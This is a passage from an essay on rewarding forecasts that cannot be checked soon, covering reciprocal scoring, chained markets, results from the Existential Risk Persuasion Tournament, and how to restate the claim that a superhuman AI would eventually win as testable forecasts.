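*Reciprocal scoring* is an attempt to reward careful answers to questions that no one can settle, such as what would have happened if governments had prepared when they didn't, or that no one can settle soon enough to reward the forecaster, such as what will happen by 2100. Karger and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same.

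People could also match one another without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can all win by answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna, at least, will always do serious research, they can match her only by doing the research too.

In an online experiment in June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and a second group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A third group received prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered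 each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for the best Brier scores, so people trying to match them had as their target a group that had been promised a reward for accuracy. Nobody could promise that reward for forecasts of what would have happened if history had gone differently, because there is no outcome to score them against.

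Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The two teams gave similar answers. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander compares their answers with the best study he knew of and finds their ranking of the policies roughly reasonable. He wouldn't be very impressed by a perfect match, since forecasters might find the same study and repeat it.

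The method's main weakness is that it rewards a shared mistake. Someone who thinks the other group is too calm about AI will score better by predicting that group's answer than by giving her own. If A had to predict the median of a group of people like B, she would write 2% for prepared defenders, and nobody would learn that she believed 20%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That assumption is fair for next month's oil prices but not here, because A thinks B's whole group is wrong.

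*Carroll Mechanisms (2026)* similarly concludes that when a market settles without any outcome to check, traders have reason to be truthful only if they share a "common prior", meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration shared their information at length, and their forecasts still differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

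Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster who expects the other group not to have it has an incentive to ignore it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Two friends in different groups could also agree on a number in advance, so the organizers have to keep secret who is in each group.

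Alexander describes a chain of markets that keeps some connection with reality when forecasting an outcome in 2100. Traders today could bet on the price of a similar market in five years. Traders in that market would bet on the price of the next one, and so on until the last market resolves on the outcome itself. A and B could likewise predict what an expert panel will say in 2031 about the chance of an AI win. They would get a score in five years, and it would depend partly on what AI had done by then.

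### What the first scores have shown

Forecasters have begun to get scores on early questions about AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about the near and distant future in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

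Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each had given to the progress that actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
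| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Someone who had trusted both equally about AI progress should now put 72% of her trust in the experts if she treats the four results as a single surprise, or more than 98% if she treats them as independent. The results weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models affected all four, so the right figure is probably much closer to 72%. Even a move from 50% to 72% is larger than the change the observer would make if AI failed to beat unprepared defenders for ten years.

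Over the full set of questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, the experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general belief in fast technological progress made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones.

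Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The same would be true of the final forecast on A and B's sheet. A rule that always gave AI a 0% chance of winning would get a perfect score every time until AI won, so B's excellent 0.0004 wouldn't show that he understood AI.

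The institute had hoped to find out whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the distant future. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. So far, the tournament does not support claims that better forecasters are either more or less worried than others.

A connection may still exist. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, which would hide a modest correlation. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The next large group resolves in 2030 and may give a clearer answer.

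For now, the observer should carry less trust from the copying question to the final forecast than the arithmetic allows. If the answer is yes, A was right about copying but may still be wrong about armies. The revisions that A and B wrote down beforehand are a safer guide. B committed to moving from 10% to 18% after a yes, whatever the observer thinks of his record.

### Whether it is still the same claim

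A defender of the original claim can object that A is a different claim. "A superhuman AI would eventually win" didn't mention ten years, 45 matches or the armed forces of half the world. If AI hasn't won ten years after day one, the original claim could still be true.

The objection is correct, and critics of the claim should accept it. A failed forecast on this sheet would be evidence against a quick AI win under these conditions, but it wouldn't show that AI could never win. It wouldn't even show that people had kept control of their future, since the sheet doesn't count a gradual handover as a win. B would therefore be wrong to say that the whole worry had been refuted.

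No single sheet has to capture everything that the claim might mean. If the defender thinks ten years is too short, she can write 30 or 100. She can choose a harder test if she doesn't think network matches show superhuman ability, or define a quiet transfer of power if she expects one. She knows better than her critics what she has in mind, so she should write the sheet herself. She may also find that she had never decided between several very different claims. In that case, the restatement hasn't distorted her view, because she didn't have a definite one.

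If A refuses to choose a single deadline, she can still give rough probabilities of a win by several dates. Suppose she puts 85% on AI eventually beating unprepared defenders after day one. She might give 60% for a win within 10 years, 75% within 30 and 82% within 100. Only three percentage points of her 85% then fall after the last deadline. If another believer put 5% on the first 100 years and 80% on the time after that, no one alive on day one would be likely to see that forecast proved wrong. But this believer would be predicting that people will probably stay in charge for a century after day one, which few listeners would have guessed from "AI would eventually win".
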